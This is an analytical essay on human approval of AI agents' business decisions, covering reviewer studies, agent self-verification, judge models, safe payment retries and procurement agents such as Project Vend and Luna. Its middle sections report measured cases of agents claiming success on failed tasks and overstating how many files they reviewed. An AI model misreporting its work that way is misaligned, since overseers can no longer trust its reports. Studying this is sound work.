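Hiring managers seem to overrule software less successfully. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Early departures are expensive in these jobs because all the workers who left had started with paid training, and half had gone within 99 days.

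Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers at the firms that recorded output per hour. Their study was observational, and they had no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The researchers tried to allow for this, but the retailer's experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned stores at random.

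### What the reviewer knows and the software doesn't

The buyers' success with new parts suggests that an approver may know things the software doesn't. In the invoice example, the clerk could phone the buyer about the missing valves. Salespeople who sell to other businesses also pick up information that is hard to put into a database. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a field experiment and simulations in which combining automated and human pricing could earn more than using either alone. The software applied pricing rules consistently, while the salespeople interpreted cues that nobody could code.

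People can often override software without knowing anything it doesn't. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders that a stock system recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. They may have acted on local knowledge or out of habit. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) reports only weak evidence that planners used relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead. When they lowered a forecast, they usually improved it, especially if the change was large. They might have known about a lost customer, for example, but someone without that knowledge could have made the same improvement after noticing that the forecasts were usually too high.

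Advocates of automation can answer that companies should give the software the missing information. The agent in the invoice example found the buyer's email about the price. As companies connect agents to more of their records, approvers will lose some of their advantage, although a supplier's remark over lunch may never be recorded. Many approvers are also worse informed than the agent. A clerk who sees only the agent's two-line summary and a button cannot discover that the email was about a different valve. A company can test whether its reviewers know things the software doesn't by asking them why they rejected each decision and counting the reasons that rest on facts the software could not have seen.

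Some errors are obvious without special knowledge. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that pricing algorithms raised to $23 million, and thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost small vendors up to £100,000. Almost any reviewer would have caught these prices, but so would a preset minimum and maximum, without the expense of a review each time. A company applying the break-even rule should count only the errors that remain after such cheap checks. If those checks remove half of the $10 expected loss, a $2 review must prevent at least 40% of the remaining $5 to break even.

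### Redesigning the review

Mitchell and colleagues accept that approvers get worse with time, but they blame the way developers and employers set up the job and conclude that companies should redesign it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them and repeatedly interrupts the user for permission. For a user trying to get work done, approving is the quickest way to continue.

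The table gives some of their proposals.

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| The agent's answer sways the reviewer | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's |
| Too many requests | The agent asks only about consequential actions, or presents related ones as a batch |
| Fatigue | Breaks, and rotation between tasks |
| Fading skills | Regular work without the agent |
| Pressure to approve | Reviewers who do not benefit from approval and have no volume targets |
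| Nobody knows whether review works | Known errors planted among the agent's decisions |

Planting errors is especially useful because it measures the catch rate in the break-even rule. If a company plants 50 errors and its reviewers find 10, it estimates a catch rate of 20%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones, because reviewers who spot misplaced decimal points may still miss an email about the wrong valve.

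Poor review may also do harm beyond the errors it lets through. Developers often train models on people's reactions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer treats hurried approvals as proof of good work, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later reviews even more hurried. They do not demonstrate this in a deployed system.

Their paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of the research they cite concerns older automation or people using chatbots, and they describe some of the evidence on agents as early. One study they cite found that experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The experienced users in Anthropic's logs, who approved less but interrupted more, may instead have been saving their attention for the moments that seemed to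 need it, although it isn't clear from the logs whether they chose the right ones.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than following a plan of many steps while an agent carries it out. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since users rarely study explanations closely, and explanations can be wrong or persuade people too easily. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself, but that comparison doesn't show whether the person improves on the AI.

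The proposals have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Careful review also takes longer. If requiring reviewers to first record an independent decision raises the cost of a review from $2 to $6, the reviewer in the original example must catch 60% of the errors instead of 20% to justify the expense. A company could rarely afford this for routine purchases such as printer paper.

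### Fewer, better reviews

Brandwine objects to repeated approval, and a company could address much of that objection by asking for approval less often. But even a rested, unhurried approver may still make the software's decisions worse if they have less skill than the software and no extra information. Hiring managers can take days over a decision, and the people who misjudged hotel reviews had an AI that was better at the task than they were.

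Reviewing only the cases with the largest expected losses also gives reviewers more time on each case for the same money. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions with an average expected loss of $10 each, or $100,000 in all. Reviewing every decision at $2 costs $20,000. Suppose also that 2,000 of the decisions carry 90% of the expected loss. The expected loss is then $45 for each of these and $1.25 for each of the other 8,000. Spending $2 to review one of the smaller cases loses money even if the reviewer catches every error. For the same $20,000, the company could spend $10 on each of the 2,000 larger cases. The reviewer would have five times as long per case and would need to catch only about 22% of the errors to cover the cost.

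The claim that human approval adds little is most convincing for low-stakes, routine decisions in which the approver has the same information as the software and judges no better. It is much weaker for a large payment to a new supplier when an experienced buyer has time to investigate. Neither kind of review would have caught Zillow's mistake, because it was not visible in any single home purchase.

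Selective review also depends on choosing the right cases. A company can pick them using facts it holds independently of the agent, such as the size of a payment, a supplier's first invoice or a recent change of bank details. Letting the agent refer cases it rates as uncertain takes less work and is more flexible, but an agent that has misread the buyer's email may not refer the invoice, because it has wrongly treated the price as confirmed.

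## Whether a system can check its own decisions

The "self-correcting" systems that Gorpynich envisions would take over much of the checking that approvers do now. Briefly's *6 AI breakthroughs that will define 2026*, a list of predictions, goes further. It describes the build-up of errors over many steps as the biggest obstacle to scaling up agents, and predicts that self-verification will solve this in 2026, so that people need not oversee every step. If this happens, it would establish the third premise in the case for removing approvers, that the system can check its own decisions well enough. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how well agents do this.

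### How errors build up

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to settle an invoice, such as searching for emails, opening the order and writing to the supplier. Suppose also that it gets each step right 99% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the agent fails on about two invoices in five.

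Checking helps only if the agent detects an error and repairs it. If its checks detect 60% of errors and it repairs half of those, it removes 30% of its errors. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.7%, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises to 0.993^50, or about 70%. To reach 95%, the agent would have to remove about 90% of its errors.

| Share of errors the agent finds and repairs | Error rate per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
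|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 70% | 25% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 82% | 45% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 95% | 82% |

Checks can also introduce errors, because an agent may "repair" a step that was right. If it did this to one correct step in 330, it would cancel the benefit of removing 30% of its errors.

This calculation is too pessimistic for some work, because an agent can repeat a failed search without harm and a later step may expose an earlier mistake. But an early mistake can also cause errors in every later step, including the checks. For example, if an agent opens the email about the wrong valve, it will check everything after that against the wrong price.

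### Five kinds of check

The table lists five ways to check the agent's payment of €19,680 for 480 valves at €41 each, ordered roughly from least to most independent.

| Check | Example | What the check shares with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads its answer | It looks at the email again and confirms €41 | The model, the evidence and the agent's earlier reasoning |
| Repeated runs vote | Five fresh runs each work out the payment, and the majority wins | The model and usually the evidence |
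| A second model judges | Another model reads the agent's log and approves or objects | The evidence the agent collected, and often its account of it |
| The software runs a test | A program multiplies quantity by price and compares the result with the payment | The inputs, and the agent's understanding of the task if it wrote the test |
| The software reads the outcome from the authoritative record | A query to the bank shows whether €19,680 left the account | Very little, if the agent cannot edit the record |

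The order is only a guide. An agent that believes the price is €41 will write a test that expects €19,680, and the payment will pass. A second model that looks up the signed contract for itself is more independent than that test. Even the bank's record shows only that the money left the account, so a company has to confirm the price from another record.

Taking the majority answer from several runs reduces random mistakes. If five runs are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if all five rely on the same misleading email, they will produce the same wrong price, and their agreement will make that price look certain.

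A second checker has the same weakness. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, three times the rate for independent checkers. The second checker misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, even though it misses only 20% of errors overall. At a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. A company considering another checker should therefore measure how many errors it catches among those that got past the existing checks, because its overall catch rate can be misleading.

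### How often agents find their own mistakes

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that language models without outside feedback failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems by correcting themselves, and sometimes made them worse. Those models could only reread what they had written, whereas today's agents can run a program and see whether it crashes. The finding is now mostly of historical interest, though it still shows the risk of relying on checks that add no new information.

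Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In one of their examples, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. Before finishing, the agent tests the script on an address that includes a port number, finds that the script mistook the address for the database's name, and fixes the script.

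To measure how well such checks work, the researchers rebuilt the computer's state at the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, then ran the benchmark's official test on that solution. This let them compare the agent's verdict with whether the solution was correct before checking began. Language models located these points and classified the checks, so some labels may be wrong.

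| Measure | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Solutions passing the check that were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

The agents hardly ever skipped the check, but they missed almost four in ten wrong solutions and, on average, repaired about half of the errors they found. At these rates, checking removes about 30% of errors, as in the 50-step example, although these agents checked complete solutions rather than every step. Repair rates ranged from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest.

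Checking was still worth doing. The agents' success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. A company that runs such an agent should let it test its work but should not treat a passed test as proof, because only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

That last figure depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are. The rates in the table imply that only about a third of the first solutions were correct. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 routine decisions, gets 99% of them right, and checks them as well as the agents in the experiment did. Of the 100 wrong decisions, the check catches 61 and passes 39. It also passes about 8,900 of the 9,900 correct ones, so 99.6% of the decisions that pass are right. A pass is far more trustworthy here than in the experiment because more of the decisions were right to begin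 with, even though the check is no better.

The alarms would be much less reliable. The check would hold back nearly 1,000 correct decisions along with 61 wrong ones, so only about 6% of the decisions it held back would contain an error. If people reviewed all of them, the company would still need reviewers for a tenth of its decisions. If the agent tried to fix them itself, it could spoil nearly 1,000 correct decisions.

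Developers can train agents to check their own work better. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model attempt each task and a stronger model take over to check and repair the result. They then trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part of the work. On three models, this raised the share of tasks solved in a single run by 10 to 17 percentage points. It also worked better than training the smaller model on tasks that the stronger model had done from start to finish. In that case, the smaller model would have learned to check the stronger model's work, which probably contains different mistakes from its own.

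### Reports of success that the records contradict

An approver on holiday might reasonably ask the agent for a daily list of what it has done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report success on tasks they haven't completed. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

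Advani used 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The agents, which used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 times. He classified the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and a manual check of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the classifications.

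False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, or about one in ten of all runs. In the telecom tasks they made up only 3% of failures. There the simulated customer could check the state of the phone or account independently, which may have kept the agent from falsely reporting success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one such domain and it produced just 15 false successes.

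Models that reason at length before answering did no better as a group. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate of false successes, at 79% of its failures, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 13%. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the request should have worked without checking the database.

He found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, where the agent records success or failure in a database field. Among failed runs in which the agent recorded a result, it recorded success in 75.8%. The figure excludes runs that stopped without recording anything and two agent designs that always recorded success. It also comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, which are now old. It is most useful as evidence that the problem does not depend on how a researcher interprets an agent's wording.

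An agent can also misreport how much work it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour, which they call overclaiming, by comparing the agent's final report with the log of its actions. They asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or turn a software team's backlog into a plan. All the files would have fitted into each model's working memory.

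In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if a single distinctive line from it had reached the agent. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all reviews were misleading about their coverage. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

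The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but a reader of their reports would know that someone still had to check the files. Telling agents to divide the work among subagents, copies that each take a part, led to more complete reviews. For every model tested, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

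Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and tedious because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore weak evidence about an agent that only has to read one invoice and one order. They are more relevant when an agent is asked to go through 300 supplier contracts and list those with a price-adjustment clause. There, a company can quickly find the contracts the agent never opened by comparing its log with the full list.

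Newer models still make false claims of success. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots in tasks such as folding a T-shirt and inserting a graphics card. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed to have finished the task in 82% of its failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 71%. This is only indirect evidence about business software, because judging a folded T-shirt from a camera image is very different from checking a ledger.

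### Why a second model often misses the error

Many companies that worry about false success have another model read the agent's log. Every team that Pan and colleagues interviewed about its model judges also used human review, and Advani's results support that caution. He tested five judge models with five sets of instructions, and gave some of them the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. He scored each judge by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. The best judge scored 0.64, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

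If a company has people inspect a random 10% of its runs, it will find about 10% of the false successes. The 10% of runs that the best judge ranked as most suspect contained 13% of them. The judges tended to rate runs with confident closing messages as successful, and false successes contain such messages by definition. In AppWorld, where there were no closing messages, the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, and scored no better than 0.54.

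A simple statistical classifier did much better. It was trained on word patterns from past runs, and the 10% of runs it flagged contained 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms. Its score fell from about 0.83 to below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its classification in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. It can help a company decide which runs people should review, but it doesn't check whether the refund exists.

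None of Advani's five judges is a leading model any longer, so a stronger judge might do better. Park and Choi tested whether the judge's strength is what matters. Their agent edited the sign-up page of an imaginary web service over six rounds, trying to attract more sign-ups. After each round, a gatekeeper decided whether to keep the change. A program that the agent could not access simulated visitors and counted the sign-ups. Park and Choi compared three gatekeepers and ran each three times.

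| Gatekeeper | Changes accepted, out of six | Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | Final sign-ups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 6 | 56% | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the page and the changes | 3 | 44% | 87 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 2.7 | 0%, by definition | 113 |

The agent reported an improvement every time. In one run it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing unnecessary steps and rewriting the page. It then added testimonials and other standard marketing devices, each of which it predicted would help, and sign-ups fell to 91. The stronger judge accepted four of the ten harmful changes and rejected three of the eight helpful ones.

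The researchers then gave the agent and the judge a goal that anyone could check by looking at the page. The page had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. With this goal, the same judge accepted no useless changes. In an earlier version of the test, where the judge saw only part of the text, 17% of the changes it accepted were useless. The agent's own verdicts were still worthless, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

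This was a small pilot with simulated visitors. Its main result was close to inevitable, because the researchers chose how the visitors would react to page length and testimonials, and no judge could have worked that out from the page. A human marketing expert would also have been guessing. But companies often ask for this kind of judgement, such as whether a discount will bring in enough extra orders to pay for itself. A stronger model may guess better, but the company can only find out from its sales figures.

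Missing evidence does not fully explain why judges fail, because Advani's judges did poorly even with the task specification and the outputs of the agent's tools. The agent's own account of its work may also mislead them. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the final camera images that their robot agents had already received. It recognised 70% of the false claims by Claude Opus 5.5 and 81% of those by GPT-6 Astra, for which the judge was the same model. So a copy of the deciding model can catch many of its errors if it starts afresh and looks at the result. The agents had usually not looked again before claiming to be finished.

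A company considering such a judge would also need to know how often it rejects correct work. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a judge that rejects just 5% of the agent's correct work would raise about six false alarms for every real error it caught.

### Reading the outcome after acting

Suppose the agent sends the supplier €19,680 and the connection times out before the bank replies. The payment may have failed, in which case the agent should send it again. Or the bank may have made the payment and the confirmation got lost, in which case sending it again would pay the supplier twice. If the agent has only the timeout message, it cannot tell which happened, however well it reasons.

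*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes two remedies for when an agent does not know whether a payment went through. The payment system can let the agent look up what happened, or the agent can attach a unique reference to the payment. The bank then treats a second request with the same reference as a repeat and pays only once, so the agent can safely try again without knowing what happened the first time. Engineers call such a request idempotent.

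Wang tested both remedies with three models by deliberately causing faults. Each comparison kept the task, model and fault the same and changed only what the tools allowed the agent to do. When a confirmation was lost, tools with the second kind of safeguard reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points. When a tool reported the wrong result, letting the agent check the actual state reduced false statements about the outcome by 28 points. In a smaller test, where an action was only partly completed, the reduction was 52 points.

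Looking up the outcome brought a benefit of 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid the errors in question. GPT-5.6 Sol may still need the check, because its caution about the result of a single action may not extend to a long list of files. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, 56 of its 59 incomplete reviews misled the reader.

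Because Wang caused the faults on purpose, his figures measure how much a safeguard helps when a fault occurs, not how often it would help in normal use. If a bank loses one confirmation in 100,000, the reference prevents very few duplicate payments. But it costs almost nothing, and less than having a person approve every payment.

Checking every action does not guarantee that the whole task succeeds. When Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether a robot had grasped or placed an object, the share of failures that ended in a false claim fell only from 88% to 81%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75% but did not raise the success rate, and 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. Similarly, an agent could confirm that it had sent an email, updated an order and made a payment, but still have paid for the wrong order. The final check has to compare the whole outcome with the original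 request.

### Checking against the wrong goal

All these checks verify a decision against a goal that someone has already chosen. In Park and Choi's experiment, the goal was the number of sign-ups. The agent stopped asking new users to confirm their email addresses, and the measured count rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified users, and most companies would probably agree. A gatekeeper that used only the count would have kept the change.

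The measurement was the most independent check in the experiment, but it could not detect a badly chosen goal. A judge with general knowledge of business could, even though it was poor at predicting sign-ups. This is an argument for using both, the measurement to test whether a change worked and the judge to assess whether the company wants the result.

Neither records nor automatic checks can replace validation by someone with the authority to change the goal. If a company rewards a refund agent for closing cases quickly, the agent can close every case within a minute, and the records will show that it did. Someone has to decide to measure separately whether customers got the refunds they were owed. Automatic checks can also be faulty, and a faulty check may pass bad changes as fast as the agent can make them.

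### From coding tests to business decisions

Self-verification works best when the agent can see the whole goal, test the result quickly and undo a failed attempt. Programming often meets all three conditions, which helps explain why the agents studied by Luo and colleagues gained so much from checking. Business decisions vary much more in how well they meet these conditions.

| Question about a decision | Where the answer is | When it is available |
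|---|---|---|
| Does the invoice match the order and the delivery? | Order and warehouse records | At once |
| Did the supplier receive the right amount? | Bank records | Minutes to days |
| Was €41 the agreed price? | A signed contract, or the buyer's memory | At once, if someone wrote it down |
| Was 500 the right number of valves to order? | Later demand | Weeks |
| Was the house worth the offer? | Resale price | Months |

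The results from coding and app tasks carry over best to the first two questions, where software can easily expose a false success by comparing the agent's report with a record. An agent that orders parts can check that it placed the intended order, but not whether customers will want them. Zillow's offers belong in the last row because the company would have paid too much even if it had verified that every offer followed its pricing model.

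Business actions are also harder to test in advance than code. A programmer can test software repeatedly before releasing it, but a company can fully test a payment only by making it. Companies can simulate payments in a copy of the system, but the copy will not include changes that nobody has reported, such as a supplier's switch to a new bank.

Benchmark error rates do not carry over to ordinary business operations, because researchers choose tasks difficult enough to separate good models from bad ones, and most invoices are easier to process. Tau2-bench comes closest to ordinary business, since its agents handle refunds and cancellations under a company's rules, but its customers are simulated. Agents should fail less often on easier work, but their remaining failures may not be easier to notice. In AppWorld, false claims made up 88% of the reported failures on the easiest tasks and 70%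 on the hardest.

These experiments do not support the forecast that self-verification would solve the build-up of errors in 2026. Agents that find 61% of their errors and repair half of those complete long tasks noticeably more reliably, but many of the tasks would still fail. Models keep improving, and training on checks clearly helps. The strongest agent in Luo and colleagues' study already repaired three-quarters of the errors it found. But an agent can repair only the errors it detects, and no agent in that study detected more than 72% of its wrong solutions.

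The advocate's case is stronger if "the system" includes software that reads the bank's records and rejects a payment with a duplicate reference. This check is independent verification, although some vendors would call the whole product self-verifying. A buyer can ask which record each check reads, whether the agent can change that record, and what the software does when the record doesn't match the agent's decision.

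A company that already runs an agent can measure its rate of false success by taking a random sample of the tasks the agent reported as done and looking each one up in the ledger. If 300 sampled payments are all there, the true rate is probably below 1%. To find out how many of the payments were for the wrong amount, someone would also have to compare them with the contracts.

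## Buying and ordering without approval

Software can decide how many goods to order, from whom and on what terms. A company can confirm from its bank records that a payment went through, but whether it should have bought the goods depends on those earlier decisions. Some of the software's mistakes show up within minutes, while others take months to appear.

### From need to payment

The table follows a purchase of valves from the decision to order them to the payment.

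| Decision | What software can base it on | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| How many valves to order, and when | Stock records and a demand forecast | Weeks or months later, as a shortage or unused stock |
| Which supplier to use | Quotes, certificates and past deliveries | After delivery, if the valves are late or faulty |
| What price and payment date to accept | Limits set by a buyer, and other quotes | Possibly never, if nobody compares prices |
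| Whether to accept the delivery | A count and an inspection | At once for a missing valve, later for a hidden fault |
| Whether to pay the invoice | The order, the receipt and the invoice | At once, if the three records disagree |

Fixed rules can handle much of a company's buying and ordering. A stock system can reorder valves when the remaining stock falls to what the factory will use before the next delivery, plus a reserve. Managers often override such systems, however. To decide whether to pay, companies use a three-way match, in which software compares the order (what the company agreed to buy), the goods receipt (what the warehouse recorded) and the invoice (what the supplier wants to be paid for).

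In the invoice example, the match finds the 20 missing valves and the extra euro charged per valve. It also catches an invoice for an order that nobody placed. ABP Live's *Just Because AI Can Act Independently Doesn't Mean It Should*, an opinion piece by the head of a software company, points out that conventional automation may be enough when an invoice meets preset conditions. An agent is more useful when the records disagree and someone has to find out why.

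The match checks whether the records agree with one another, which doesn't show whether the purchase was sensible. If someone orders 5,000 valves for a factory that needs 500, and the supplier delivers and bills for 5,000, the records agree. They also agree if the valves corrode within a month. If the buyer accepted a price of €60 for a valve that others sell at €40, the match will confirm that the company owes €60. The match is weaker still if one agent can edit both the order and the receipt, which is one reason companies separate ordering from receiving.

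### Negotiating with small suppliers

Walmart has let software agree terms with suppliers for several years. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% of its more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it saved. On a contract worth $50,000 a year, for example, a 1.5% saving is $750, which doesn't pay for many hours of a buyer's time. Walmart instead used a chatbot from the software company Pactum to negotiate with these suppliers.

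The pilot covered things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. ProcureCon Supply Chain, quoting Harvard Business Review, reports that Walmart invited 100 small suppliers and that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained 35 more days to pay. The vendor blog Packative reports 89 suppliers instead of 100. Either way, the results come from roughly 60 agreements.

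According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, van Hoek, DeWitt and Lacity co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article. DeWitt was a sourcing executive at Walmart, so the company had a part in reporting its own results. Because many of these suppliers were on terms that nobody had negotiated, the savings are good evidence that negotiating was worthwhile, but not that the chatbot negotiates better than a human buyer.

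Some of Walmart's gain came at its suppliers' expense. If Walmart can borrow at 6% a year, paying 35 days later saves it about 0.6% of the purchase price. A small supplier that borrows at 12% loses about twice that, and may try to recover it by raising its next quote.

Walmart has since extended the system to transport rates and some goods for resale. Packative reports more than 2,000 suppliers, a 68% agreement rate and savings of about 3%, and says roughly three-quarters of small suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for these claims. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, however, suppliers competing for new business often suspect that buyers use automated negotiations only to push down the current supplier's price.

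According to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart now negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert still approves the final agreement.

Even without an approver, people make many of the decisions in advance. Pactum explains that the customer sets the request and the limits once, and Pactum's agents then negotiate with every supplier in scope. If the limits hold, the software can only make deals that the customer has already declared acceptable. A supplier that refuses can presumably stay on its old terms, which is a safe default. The main danger is a badly chosen limit, because the software would apply it to every supplier.

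### Agents that run a shop

In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs, an agent also chose the products and set the prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees sent it requests over the office chat system. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

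The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up their cost, bought many of them and sold them at a loss. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The agent could see what it had paid for each item and browse suppliers' websites, and it had to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed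 in the same period and customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

A person still approved every purchase in the second phase, because Anthropic deliberately gave the agent no way to pay. The profits are therefore not evidence that the agent could have managed without an approver.

Anthropic also tried an AI manager, a second agent that set sales targets and approved or refused the shopkeeper's financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager granted requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots to both agents running on the same model, an example of correlated errors. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, both agents were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds. Another employee then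 told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

These were small businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports a little over $14,000 in total sales across seven vending machines. They were also easy to exploit. According to Futurism, when Wall Street Journal reporters took over a machine with a $1,000 balance, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they also talked it into giving away its entire stock.

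Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna much more freedom. Luna has run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. A monitoring system alerts staff when Luna breaks its instructions, and they can step in. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, about $60,000 was left and the shop had taken in about $20,000. Running the AI had cost about another $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

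The loss is probably larger than the $40,000 drop in the budget. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month plus $20,000 for the AI comes to $57,500. If all of that came from the budget and sales, almost nothing would be left for stock and wages. But new shops often lose money, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. A Stockholm café run by another of the company's agents had a better start, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but that article covers only the café's first two weeks.

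Simulations make it easier to compare models. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark from Andon Labs, tests how well agents run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule.

The current version gives each agent $500 and a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Claude Opus 5 led the results that TechFeed reported in July 2026, with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. A model that regularly lost track of its deliveries could hardly have multiplied its money 22-fold, although an average can hide a bad run. Newer models seem largely to have overcome this failure, at least in simulation. They still fall far short of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong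 human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

### A cheaper vendor, a larger order and a faster payment

An agent can do its assigned task for a year and still buy badly because the task leaves something out. In Chandra's *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, the head of an AI company imagines an agent that must keep a factory supplied as cheaply as possible. It finds a cheaper vendor, changes the order and speeds up the payment. The following figures are invented to show how this could go wrong.

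The factory usually buys 500 valves at €40 each. The agent finds a vendor that charges €34 each for orders of at least 700, with 2% off if the company pays on delivery instead of 30 days later.

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the cheaper vendor | The firm is registered and its bank account is genuine | Pass |
| Order 700 valves for €23,800 | The order is below the €25,000 limit | Pass |
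| Pay €23,324 on delivery | The order, receipt and invoice match | Pass |

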